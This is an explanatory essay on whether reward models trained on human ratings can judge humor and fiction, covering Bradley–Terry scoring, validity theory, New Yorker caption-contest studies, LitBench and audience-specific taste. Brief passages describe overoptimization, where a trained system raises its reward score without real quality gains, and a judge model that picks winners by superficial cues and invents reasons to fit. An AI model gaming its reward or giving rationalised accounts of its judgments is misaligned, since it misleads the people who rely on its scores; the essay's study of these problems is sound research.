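# Can learned reward models capture subjective qualities like humor and emotional impact?

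## How a reward model learns from ratings and what would make it valid

A reward model is a program that learns from people's ratings or choices how to score new work. Chatbot developers use reward models to steer training toward answers that people like, and in the last few years researchers have applied the same method to jokes, cartoon captions and short stories. But there is no correct score for a joke, and people disagree about what is funny, so it is unclear whether a reward model's scores hold for anyone beyond the people who supplied the ratings.

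*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) illustrates its joke-ranking system with two jokes about pi. In one, someone who is asked how many digits of pi they know replies that they know them all but forget the order. In the other, the speaker keeps telling a friend with a fear of pi that it's irrational. A language model compared the jokes on 17 features. It put the digits joke ahead on subverting expectations and natural dialogue, and the irrational joke ahead on wordplay and economy of words. A regression fitted to earlier human votes then weights such features to predict which joke people will choose. Votes from people who love puns would produce different weights than votes from people who groan at them. If the digits joke scored 1.2 and the irrational one 0.4, the scores would therefore predict a preference for the digits joke only among people whose tastes resemble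 the voters'.

### From ratings to preference pairs

Ratings come in several forms, and the usual training method reduces them all to preference pairs, each made up of two works and a label for the one raters preferred. The most direct way to get these pairs is to ask people to compare two works. Tikhonov and Ivanov collected 2,543 comparisons in 391 sessions on Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare machine-written one-liners. Visitors could also answer that both jokes were good or both were bad, but the researchers dropped those answers before training. Reddit votes provide pairs with less effort, since a joke with many upvotes counts as preferred to one with few. Tikhonov and Ivanov treat these labels as noisy because votes also depend on how visible a post was and when it went up.

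Ratings on a scale need more processing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or other distracting ways.

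Converting ratings into pairs limits what a reward model can learn. Readers of *The New Yorker* rate the captions submitted to its weekly cartoon contest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compiles 284 million of these ratings from 365 contests. The average rating was 1.21, and even the ten best captions in a contest averaged only 1.82, below "somewhat funny". Pairs made from these ratings would not show how low they were, because a pair records which caption was rated higher but not how funny either one was. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice also discards the strength of a preference and keeps only its direction. Meta used preference strength in its Llama 2 models, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

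Filtering for agreement has its own drawback when the subject is taste, because it removes the pairs on which annotators disagreed. High accuracy on the remaining pairs therefore applies to works on which people already tended to agree.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from pairs to scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each work has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

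P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

For the pi jokes, the gap is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the formula gives 69%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. The scale therefore has no fixed zero point, and a score of 1.2 on its own does not mean that a joke is funny.

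The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number. Training starts from poor scores and corrects them pair by pair. The error on each pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the digits joke, the error is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose the irrational joke, the error is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the gap is more than twice as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Given enough votes on one pair, the gap settles where the predicted percentage matches the observed one, so 69 votes out of 100 for the digits joke produce a gap of 0.8.

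Those 69 votes could have come from 100 raters who all found the jokes about equally good and chose almost at random, with a slight lean, or from 69 who reliably like absurd answers and 31 who reliably like puns. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator answered. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

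A single score per joke can fail to represent raters' preferences simply because their tastes differ. For example, three equally large groups of raters might rank three jokes A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of all raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three jokes the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although every rater has firm preferences.

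Because the raw scores have no absolute meaning, researchers check a reward model on preference pairs kept out of training. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred work higher. Guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, which suits many uses. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put works in the right order. Studies of commercial success usually start from a list of hits and flops instead of pairs, and they report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful work above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. With three hits and three flops, there are nine hit-flop pairs, and a model that scores the hit higher in seven of them has an AUC of about 0.78.

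### Three kinds of automatic judge

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no reasons. Some papers call it a sequence classifier. A generative reward model also learns from ratings, but it writes an assessment before giving its verdict. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model asked to rate or compare works, with no training on ratings for the task. The literature does not always distinguish generative reward models from LLM judges, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts them under one heading.

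Results on two benchmarks seem to conflict over whether scalar or generative reward models judge creative work better. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories. On 2,480 held-out pairs, the scalar and generative models each reached 78% accuracy, and the best LLM judge reached 73%. On WritingPreferenceBench, four scalar models averaged 52.7% and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%, both close to guessing, while one generative model reached 81.8% on the English pairs. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning.

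That reading is too strong. The best of the three generative models scored 81.8% in its better language, but the weakest scored 50.3% on the Chinese pairs. The study also used existing reward models rather than training any on its own annotators' judgments, and one of them, AceMath, was built for math, judging by its name. In the LitBench comparison, both kinds of model learned from the same pairs, and the written reasoning made no difference to accuracy.

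The reasons a model gives for its verdicts are somewhat suspect. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a generative model that was rewarded only for correct verdicts. During training, its verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3% agreement with assessments based on human feedback. The model was judging ordinary chatbot answers rather than fiction, but the same risk applies to fiction, where a model can pick a winner by some superficial cue and then produce reasons to fit.

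### What people do with the scores

The mildest use is ranking. *HumorRank* (2026) has an LLM judge compare jokes that different AI systems wrote for the same prompt, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the wins and losses into a leaderboard.

Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of many drafts. For a joke-writing competition, Tikhonov and Ivanov had language models write 50 candidates per prompt, discarded near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, and submitted the one their preference model ranked highest. Human voters placed the system first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

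In training, the AI system writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. Developers usually penalize the system for moving far from its starting point, to guard against overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Scoring errors can matter more in training than in ranking, because they can affect everything the system writes afterwards instead of just misplacing a joke.

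### Validity

Psychologists have long worked on measuring things that nobody can observe directly. They use the term validity for the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. A valid reward model score would measure how funny or moving a work is to a stated audience. The claim must name the audience because "funny to people who vote on Reddit jokes" and "funny" require different evidence.

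A reward model can be consistent and still miss much of what it is supposed to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to texts and checked whether seven LLM judges changed their verdicts. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when an edit left the substance unchanged, but only 0.319 for responding when an edit altered the substance.

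The classic account of validity, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), distinguishes predictive validity, which is how well a test forecasts an outcome, from construct validity, which is whether it measures the quality it is said to measure. In a hypothetical example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation shows how well the test predicts sweating. It doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead, and only further studies can separate the two. Similarly, a reward model that predicts 83% of Reddit preferences has shown predictive validity for those preferences, but calling its output a funniness score is a construct claim that needs further evidence.

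Human ratings may not be the final standard for a reward model. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a criterion, the measure a test is checked against, may be no better than the test itself. In their example, a psychiatrist rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. A test can even become more trusted than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and later trusted them over their own skin because the readings were more regular and fitted a theory of heat. A reward model might likewise track funniness better than any single rater does. But trust in thermometers also rested on melting points and gas pressures, which are evidence from outside the sense of touch, and a reward model would need comparable evidence from outside the ratings.

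Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of what a test's scores mean rather than of the test itself. Whether that meaning holds across groups of people and settings is, he argued, an empirical question that needs continued testing. He explicitly included scores for the quality of artistic products. He also named two ways a score can go wrong, both easy to find in humor data. A measure can leave out part of the quality, as a model trained on written one-liners leaves out timing and delivery. It can also include something unrelated, as Reddit votes partly reflect how visible a post was. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this body of theory to LLM judges and treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. A reward model can therefore be valid enough to rank jokes for one website but unfit to train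 a system that writes for everyone.

### Four tests

Evidence about a reward model for humor or emotion falls under four tests, listed here from the easiest to the hardest.

- The new-works test: the model scores works it did not see in training, and the researcher compares the scores with the judgments of the same raters or of the same pool of people.
- The new-raters test: the comparison is with the judgments of different people, who may differ in age, country, language or habits from those who supplied the training data.
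- The felt-response test: the comparison is with what people feel as opposed to what they report. Evidence includes laughter, facial movement and bodily signs of emotion.
- The real-audience test: the comparison is with what an audience does when it meets the work in ordinary life, such as buying tickets, watching to the end or telling friends.

Nearly every accuracy figure for reward models comes from the new-works test. Even there, disagreement among the raters limits accuracy, possibly to well under 100%. A good result is also weak evidence that the model can predict other people's judgments, because any peculiarity of the training raters helps it just as much on the held-out pairs. The joke model that Tikhonov and Ivanov trained on Reddit votes reached 83% on other Reddit pairs, but only 52% on pairs judged by hired annotators and 51% on Humor Arena pairs, which is about chance. Their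 model trained on the hired annotators' choices did better on the Reddit pairs (72%) than on pairs from its own dataset (64%), so models do not always fail to transfer. The three datasets contain different jokes as well as different raters, so some of the drop may come from the jokes. A clean new-raters test would keep the works fixed and change only the raters.

Even if a reward model predicts the ratings of every new panel, it may not be predicting amusement, because the panels all filled in similar forms and raters can agree on what to mark as funny without being amused. Someone reading captions alone at a screen may mark one as funny only because they recognize it as the kind of joke that gets that rating. If most raters do this, the model has learned to predict recognition of a well-made joke rather than amusement. Adding more raters will not reveal the difference, but a different kind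 of measure might.

Genuine laughter in a study also doesn't guarantee an audience. A comedy can close within a week even if it delights everyone who sees it. Study participants watch what the researcher shows them, but other people must first hear of the work and decide to spend an evening on it. Reviews, friends and the mood of the room also influence them.

A model can also pass one test without passing the others. For example, a model could do well on the real-audience test by forecasting ticket sales from a film's budget and release date, but it would not be measuring funniness, because it would have no information about whether anyone laughs.

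### Three views

One view is that people share enough taste for a model to learn it from enough ratings. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to 317 million human judgments of texts that include jokes and short stories. They treat preference as a sum of shared parts plus a remainder for noise and personal preference, and train models to predict the shared parts.

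Another view is that a reward model learns the taste of the particular people who rated its training data and should be named after them. Tikhonov and Ivanov express this view in their subtitle, "Humor Is an Audience".

The most skeptical view is that a work contains too little information for anyone, human or machine, to predict how people will respond to it. Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*, offers a mild form of this view in the paper by Zhang and colleagues. He says "no joke would ever fall flat" if people could infallibly predict what others find funny.

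These views differ on four factual questions. How much of the variation in people's ratings comes from differences between works that raters agree on, and how much comes from stable personal taste? Do ratings measure amusement and emotion, or only something correlated with them? Does a score still measure the same thing once an AI system is trained to raise it? Test screenings, television pilots and statistical models of hits have been tested on real audiences for far longer than reward models have, so have they predicted audience responses any better than chance?

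## The case that humor and storytelling quality can be learned from ratings

Developers train language models to do mathematics using answers that a program can check, and to be helpful using raters' comparisons of chatbot replies. Few have trained them on which of two jokes an audience found funnier. Optimists about learned taste argue that models pick the wrong joke because they haven't had enough of this training, and that enough of the right ratings would fix the problem.

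Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*. They argue that to judge a cartoon caption, a model has to see the cartoon accurately, understand the joke and know what the audience likes. Language models were already good at understanding jokes. A humor expert found that over 85% of the explanations written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, captured what was funny about a caption. Yet models often failed to pick the funnier of two captions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models lacked knowledge of the audience, and they want developers to collect preferences systematically across creative fields.

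Fein and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking stories and poems, which suggests that there are shared standards for a model to learn.

Researchers can test this argument by comparing the same model before and after training on an audience's ratings. If the argument is right, the model should judge humor and storytelling much better after training, and describing the audience to it instead should help much less.

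### The caption contest before 2025

Most of the evidence on humor comes from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of contests into a test for AI. Its ranking task pairs a finalist with a caption from the same contest that missed the final. The magazine's editors chose some of the finalists, and the researchers added others that the public had rated highly, so they could measure accuracy on each group separately.

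The scores are old, but they fit the optimists' prediction. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 55% on both the crowd's favorites and the editors' choices when given only five worked examples, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), it scored 65% and 70%, respectively. GPT-4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, scored 73% and 68% with five examples. Three people, two of whom wrote the paper, scored 84% and 65%.

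Both models identified the editors' choices better than the people did. But another fine-tuned model, which saw the captions without the cartoon or any description of it, scored 64.5% on the same choices, matching the people. A model can therefore learn to identify many of the editors' picks from the wording alone, without understanding the joke, which makes the first two models' results less impressive.

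Zhang and colleagues then released 284 million public ratings of captions. The voting site shows promising captions more often than weak ones, so a caption in the top 5% gets 821 ratings on average and one in the bottom half gets about 85. With that many votes, there is little doubt which caption voters preferred when two are far apart in the ranking.

The researchers drew one caption from a contest's top ten and another from those ranked 1000 to 1009, and asked judges to pick the funnier. Across 200 such pairs, the best GPT-4 judge chose the higher-ranked caption 67% of the time and hired crowd workers about 61%. Both figures have a standard error of more than three points, so the model's lead could be due to chance. The researchers also showed judges all ten captions from each group at once. GPT-4's best score rose to 77.5%, the crowd workers stayed below 60%, and a former cartoon editor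 of the magazine reached 94%.

Zhang and colleagues presented the editor's 94% score as evidence of how far AI trailed human experts. The score is also encouraging for optimists, because it shows that voters' preferences follow a pattern that a person with enough experience of the contest can recognize, and a model could get that experience from the ratings. But the 94% comes from comparing groups of ten, where happening to draw one weak caption from the top ten matters less, so it isn't directly comparable to the 67% for single pairs.

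### Using the ratings to write captions

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make Mistral-7B, a small open model, write better captions. They trained a reward model on pairs of captions whose ratings were far apart. They then used its scores to pick the best of many drafts (best-of-N sampling) and, separately, to train Mistral-7B itself (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a reward model. It trains Mistral-7B directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred caption in each pair more likely relative to the other.

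Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons, and a GPT-4 judge compared them with ten captions from the middle of the contestants' ranking. The original Mistral-7B won 26% of these comparisons. Best-of-N raised the win rate to 36% and DPO raised it to 31%, but with RLHF it was 25%, even though the reward model's scores went up during training.

The results changed when the judge picked the best caption from each set of ten and compared only those two. The original model won 13% of the time, best-of-N 10%, RLHF 13% and DPO 30%. The reward model could apparently filter out poor captions but not find an outstanding one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it judges captions well when they resemble its training data but misjudges the unfamiliar ones that RLHF leads the caption-writing model to produce. Changing a word or two can ruin a joke, so the reward model may misjudge even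 captions that differ only slightly from its training data.

These win rates call for caution because the GPT-4 judge chose AI captions much more often than people did. It chose the captions of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, over the contestants' top ten in 54% of comparisons. Crowd workers chose Claude's captions about 35% of the time. A former *New Yorker* editor chose them 1.6% of the time and found AI captions too wordy. The differences between the versions of Mistral-7B may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's preferences rather than what readers find funny.

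### Fine-tuning on 5,580 pairs

The optimists' best result on humor came a year later. Zhou and colleagues took 279 cartoons and made 20 preference pairs from each. Half the pairs matched a top-ten caption with one ranked 1000 to 1009, and the other half matched a caption ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the higher-ranked caption and tested it on 100 other cartoons. The model worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, after people had corrected mistakes in almost a quarter of the descriptions. It also received o1-preview's explanation of each joke.

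| Share of pairs judged as the voters did | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, no explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

Fine-tuning helped more than anything else the researchers tried. Correcting the descriptions raised the accuracy of prompted GPT-4o from 70% to 73%, and adding o1-preview's explanations raised it to 76%. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote for itself lowered it to 71%.

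The gain from fine-tuning is less clear than it appears in the table. GPT-4o scored 76.5% on a subset of 200 test pairs when given explanations, worked examples and the best prompt, but 67.3% on the full test with apparently the same help. Fine-tuning added either 6 or 15 points, depending on which score is the fair baseline.

The wide pairs are easier than the 82.4% figure might suggest, but they are not trivial. A contest draws about 6,000 captions, so one ranked 1000th still places above five sixths of them. To choose among good drafts, though, a reward model has to work on close pairs, where the best model was right 63% of the time.

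The accuracy of the experts' majority vote fell almost as far as the model's, from 84% to 66%. If people who know the contest well also struggle with close pairs, the model's mistakes may come mostly from the small gap between entries rather than from an inability to judge quality.

### Did the model match the experts?

Zhou and colleagues recruited five well-known figures from the contest world, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. The best of them was Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper. In the caption to their results, the researchers write that the fine-tuned model outperforms the best expert, but Mankoff scored three points higher than the model, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

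The sample is too small to show whether a gap of that size is real. The experts judged pairs from 50 contests, so a majority vote that was 84% accurate got 42 out of 50 right. The standard error is about five points, so the experts' true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 94%. Mankoff's 85.3% can't come from 50 pairs, since each pair changes the score by two points. It would fit 128 correct answers out of 150, so he may have judged more pairs than the others. The experts also saw slightly different pairs, such as rank 1 against rank 1000, and looked at the cartoon instead of a description.

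A bigger problem is that the experts and the model had different tasks. The experts were asked to select the funniest caption, but their answers counted as wrong when they disagreed with the voters. The model had learned from thousands of examples of what those voters preferred. On the close pairs, two experts picked the same caption 68% of the time, while the average expert agreed with the voters only 62% of the time. This suggests that the experts may share a taste that differs from the public's, but the evidence is weak because there were so few pairs.

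A model trained on one crowd's votes predicted that crowd's preferences about as well as the experts' own preferences happened to match them. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than expert-level judgment of humor, but it is still an achievement for 5,580 pairs, and it is what the optimists would predict.

### Why describing the audience barely helped

Before fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues tried the simpler method of telling the model whose taste to adopt. They wrote nine persona prompts, including one that asked the model to imagine being a white female lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York reading the magazine, and another that asked it to imagine being Mankoff.

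The lawyer prompt did best with GPT-4o, raising its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%. That is six more correct answers out of 200, which could be due to chance. The Mankoff prompt left GPT-4o at 73.5%, far below the real Mankoff's accuracy. Results with other models were inconsistent. Every persona lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, but most raised the accuracy of a Google Gemini model that had started below 50%.

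To an optimist, this shows why ratings are indispensable. GPT-4o could explain the jokes and had a description of the readers, but it became a good judge only after it saw what the readers chose. Fein and colleagues found something similar with stories. In some prompts, they asked LLM judges which story Reddit users would upvote and listed what those users tend to like. Even with the prompt that worked best for each model family, none of the judges did as well as the trained reward models.

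This evidence is also consistent with the view that a reward model learns only one audience's taste. If people largely agreed on what is funny, a model that understood jokes would need little instruction about *New Yorker* voters in particular. Zhou and colleagues come close to this view. They attribute GPT-4o's errors to a mismatch with these voters' specific taste, and they describe the remedy as alignment to particular groups and individuals.

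The persona experiment can't distinguish between these readings. It scored each persona's choices against the average rating of the whole crowd. Nobody collected ratings from female lawyers in their fifties, so the score doesn't show how closely that persona's choices matched theirs. A better experiment would compare each persona's choices with those of the people it describes.

Zhou and colleagues admit that gathering similar amounts of data for every field, culture and individual would be prohibitively difficult. One way to reduce the work is to use judgments people have already made, as Spangher and colleagues did with prizes, editors' decisions and votes. This yields more ratings, but only from audiences that leave such records.

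### Caption results from 2026

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can process images. They trained it first on podcasts and books about the contest, then on step-by-step analyses of cartoons, and finally with rewards for choosing the right caption and reasoning well about it. The largest version's score on the ranking task of Hessel and colleagues rose from 56% to 76%. Ordinary people scored 66%, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025 with no special training on captions, scored 63%.

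The gain mostly disappeared on pairs drawn by rank. On 350 wide pairs like Zhou and colleagues', the same model rose only from 54% to 63%, below o3's 69%. On 350 close pairs it scored 51%, about chance. Its training examples came from Hessel and colleagues' task, in which one caption is a finalist, so it improved most on the kind of label it was trained on. It may have done worse on the other tests because it had the wrong ratings for them. But all these labels come from a single magazine's contest, and if a model's skill depends this much on how researchers select the winners even there, the right ratings will be hard to provide.

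The human scores in the study are also odd. One professional captionist was right on every pair in Hessel and colleagues' task, but agreed with the voters on only 60% of the wide pairs and 40% of the close ones. Vural and colleagues' explanation is that experts value originality and craft, while the public prefers accessible jokes. Memory could also explain it, since the magazine publishes its finalists and someone who has followed the contest for years may recognize them. Whether the cause is taste or memory, one person's perfect score is a poor benchmark for a model.

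The newest AI systems in this comparison are from 2025. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, so the study is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 judge captions.

### Stories on Reddit

LitBench is the largest test of whether storytelling quality in fiction can be learned from ratings. Fein and colleagues built it from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt. It uses upvotes as ratings, though an author's popularity and a post's timing and visibility can distort them.

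To reduce contamination, Fein and colleagues discarded very long stories and those with fewer than 10 upvotes or fewer than 50 words. They paired two stories only if their vote counts differed by at least 25% and the story with more votes was posted later, so that a head start could not explain its lead. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they deleted pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. They trained on stories from before 2023 and tested on later ones.

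This cleaning seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. Small reward models trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule never got past about 65% on the test. When trained on a million pairs with the timing rule but without the length balancing, they reached about 70% and strongly favored the longer story. Training on the 43,827 cleaned pairs worked better than either. Some of that advantage comes from the test pairs following the same rules as the cleaned training pairs. Still, the result fits the optimists' emphasis on choosing the right ratings rather than collecting more of them.

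Training made a large difference here too. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was right on 58% of the test pairs when used as an LLM judge. The scalar reward model that scored 78% started from a Llama model of the same size and beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained judges and presumably a much larger model. The generative model that did equally well named the better story without giving reasons, and a version trained to write out its reasons first scored only 72%.

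Fein and colleagues also looked for the features that win a story votes. A simple model using 32 automatically discovered features predicted the votes with 61% accuracy. Detailed inner thoughts, self-aware storytelling and witty dialogue counted in a story's favor, while long passages of world-building and a sustained first-person focus counted against it. These are at least features of the writing, though a reader of literary novels might well weigh some of them differently.

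The reward model's results outside Reddit are less encouraging. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. Shown these pairs, 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain preferred the story the model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. The researchers count this as confirmation that the model generalizes to new stories. The result points in the right direction, but each pair came from the extremes of a large batch, which should be the easiest stories to rank correctly. Either the stories in each batch varied little in quality, or the model's scores had little to do with what these readers enjoyed.

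Results were similar on five sets of writing preferences from other researchers, mostly about AI-written drafts and edits to them. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four sets and 67% on the fifth. Optimists can answer that it had never trained on this kind of writing. Developers still rely on LitBench. *EnGRICH* (2026), which studies generative reward models that learn from human critiques, uses it for both training and testing.

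### Picking one story out of four

*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Each of the 1,133 items in its benchmark, StoryRMB, has four stories written for the same premise, and the model has to pick the best one. Guessing gives 25%, and the best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Several reward models did worse than guessing, and one scored only 15%. This is probably because existing reward models tended to score AI stories higher, while in many items the best story was the only one written by a human.

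The researchers then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on roughly 100,000 preference pairs. The version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 53.5% to 75.0%. A version based on Llama reached 61.4%, below GPT-4o's score.

This result is weaker evidence for learning from ratings than it first appears, because readers supplied few of the benchmark's labels. People ranked the stories from scratch for only 230 items, the ones on which four AI judges disagreed strongly. For another 394, the ranking came from the AI judges' votes and people checked it. If a checker could not decide, the AI ranking stood. The other 509 items each include a human-written story, which the researchers assumed was the best unless annotators were unsure.

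The training data is even less a record of readers' tastes. About 6,000 pairs were based on readership counts on Douban, a Chinese website. About 30,000 others paired a human original, labeled as preferred, with an AI rewrite designed to be worse in some respect, such as plot or style. Another 10,000 compared an AI continuation guided by the human author's text with an unguided one. AI models generated and labeled most of the rest.

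Xia and colleagues tested how much each source contributed by replacing it with the same number of pairs in which a larger AI model's story was treated as better than a smaller one's. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.9% when they replaced the Douban pairs, and to 69.9% when they replaced the rewrites. The 6,000 Douban pairs, which record what readers chose, therefore add little to StoryReward's accuracy on this benchmark. More of it comes from detecting damage that the researchers introduced on purpose. That ability may be useful for editing, but it is weak evidence that models can learn taste from ratings.

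Another experiment used human judgments throughout. For each of about 100 premises, annotators ranked 16 stories written by a larger Llama model, and each reward model then picked one. The annotators had ranked the Qwen-based StoryReward's pick above that of each of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases, and below it in 14% to 26%. However, all five of those models had scored under 50% on StoryRMB, and the comparison did not include GPT-4o.

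## The case that a reward model learns the taste of one audience

LitBench's reward model agreed with 78% of Reddit votes but only 56% of the choices that hired readers made. One explanation is that words like "funny" and "well written" leave out whose taste they describe. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, and in the same way, "funny" may be short for "funny to these people". A reward model would then learn the taste of its raters, and more ratings from the same people would only make it better at predicting that taste.

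This point about meaning doesn't settle how useful a reward model is, because a model of one group's taste would work for everyone if everyone laughed at the same jokes. The view therefore also depends on the factual claim that groups of raters differ enough for a model trained on one group to fail on another. In humor, the most direct evidence for that claim comes from Tikhonov and Ivanov.

### From joke pairs to an audience's weights

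Their system writes candidate jokes with three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5), which list associations with the required headline or words, expand and refine the list, and then combine the associations into jokes. The system also samples jokes that the models are less likely to write, because language models tend to repeat themselves. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 experiment by Jentzsch and Kersting, in which over 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes repeated the same 25.

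To find out what might matter to an audience, the researchers had a language model write 7 to 10 short notes on how the two jokes in each training pair differed. They grouped the several thousand notes by meaning, discarded the small groups and merged duplicates until 17 features remained, including a clear punchline, dark humor and self-deprecation.

A language model compares two jokes on each of these features. It gives a 1 if the first joke fits the feature better, a 0 if the second does, and a number in between if the difference is less clear. The regression on these numbers first drops features that add little, then fits stable weights to the rest.

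An audience's taste enters the reward model through the weights on the features, so two audiences can agree on what each joke is like and still choose differently. When the model compared the two pi jokes, it gave the digits joke 0.95 for subverting expectations and 0 for wordplay, which are +0.45 and −0.5 relative to the midpoint of 0.5. Leaving the other 15 features aside, an audience that cares twice as much about surprise as about wordplay would choose the digits joke, because the total is 2 × 0.45 − 0.5 = +0.4. An audience with the opposite priorities would choose the irrational joke, because the total is 0.45 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.55.

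### How well the weights transfer

The researchers fitted separate weights to the votes from Reddit, Humor Arena and the hired annotators. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, had recruited the annotators to assess a mix of jokes written by humans and machines. To test a model on its own dataset, they trained it on nine tenths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been used for testing.

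| Votes the model learned from | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| None (LLM judge) | 41% | 32% | 37% |

The Reddit model's fall to chance level closely fits the one-audience view. The three models average 75% accuracy on their own datasets and about 60% on others, so they lose more than half of their advantage over guessing.

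But a difference in taste can't be the whole explanation, because agreement between two groups is mutual. If Reddit users and the assessors had unrelated tastes, a model of the assessors' taste should fail on Reddit, yet it scored 72%. Differences between the two sets of jokes could produce this asymmetry. Suppose Reddit users mainly reward dark humor and the assessors mainly reward clear punchlines. If the darker jokes on Reddit also tend to have clearer punchlines, a model that scores jokes on their punchlines will do well there. If the two features are uncorrelated in the assessors' jokes, a model that scores jokes on dark humor will do no better than chance on them. The regression could make this worse, since its first step tends to keep only one of two correlated features.

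The assessors' model also did worse on its own raters than on either of the other groups, although a model that had learned one audience's taste should do best on that audience. The most likely reason is noise in the labels. A Reddit label adds up many people's votes, so chance affects it less. If the assessors' labels were less consistent, even a perfect model of their taste would have scored poorly on them.

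Transfer also depended on how the language model described the jokes. When it scored each joke alone instead of comparing two, the model trained on the assessors' votes fell from 72% to 46% on Reddit, though the votes and jokes were the same. A failure to transfer can therefore come from poor measurement of the jokes as well as from a difference between audiences.

Tikhonov and Ivanov give no margins of error for these accuracies, and they state the number of comparisons only for Humor Arena. If a test had 200 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 3.5 points. The gap between 64% and 66% could then easily be due to chance, but the gap between 52% and 72% would still be unlikely to be.

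### Judges that learned from no audience

The table's last row shows the results when the researchers asked a language model which joke was better, without giving it the features or any votes. It agreed with people less often than chance. On the assessors' pairs, it chose the less popular joke 68% of the time, so reversing all its answers would have given a higher score than that of the model trained on those assessors' votes.

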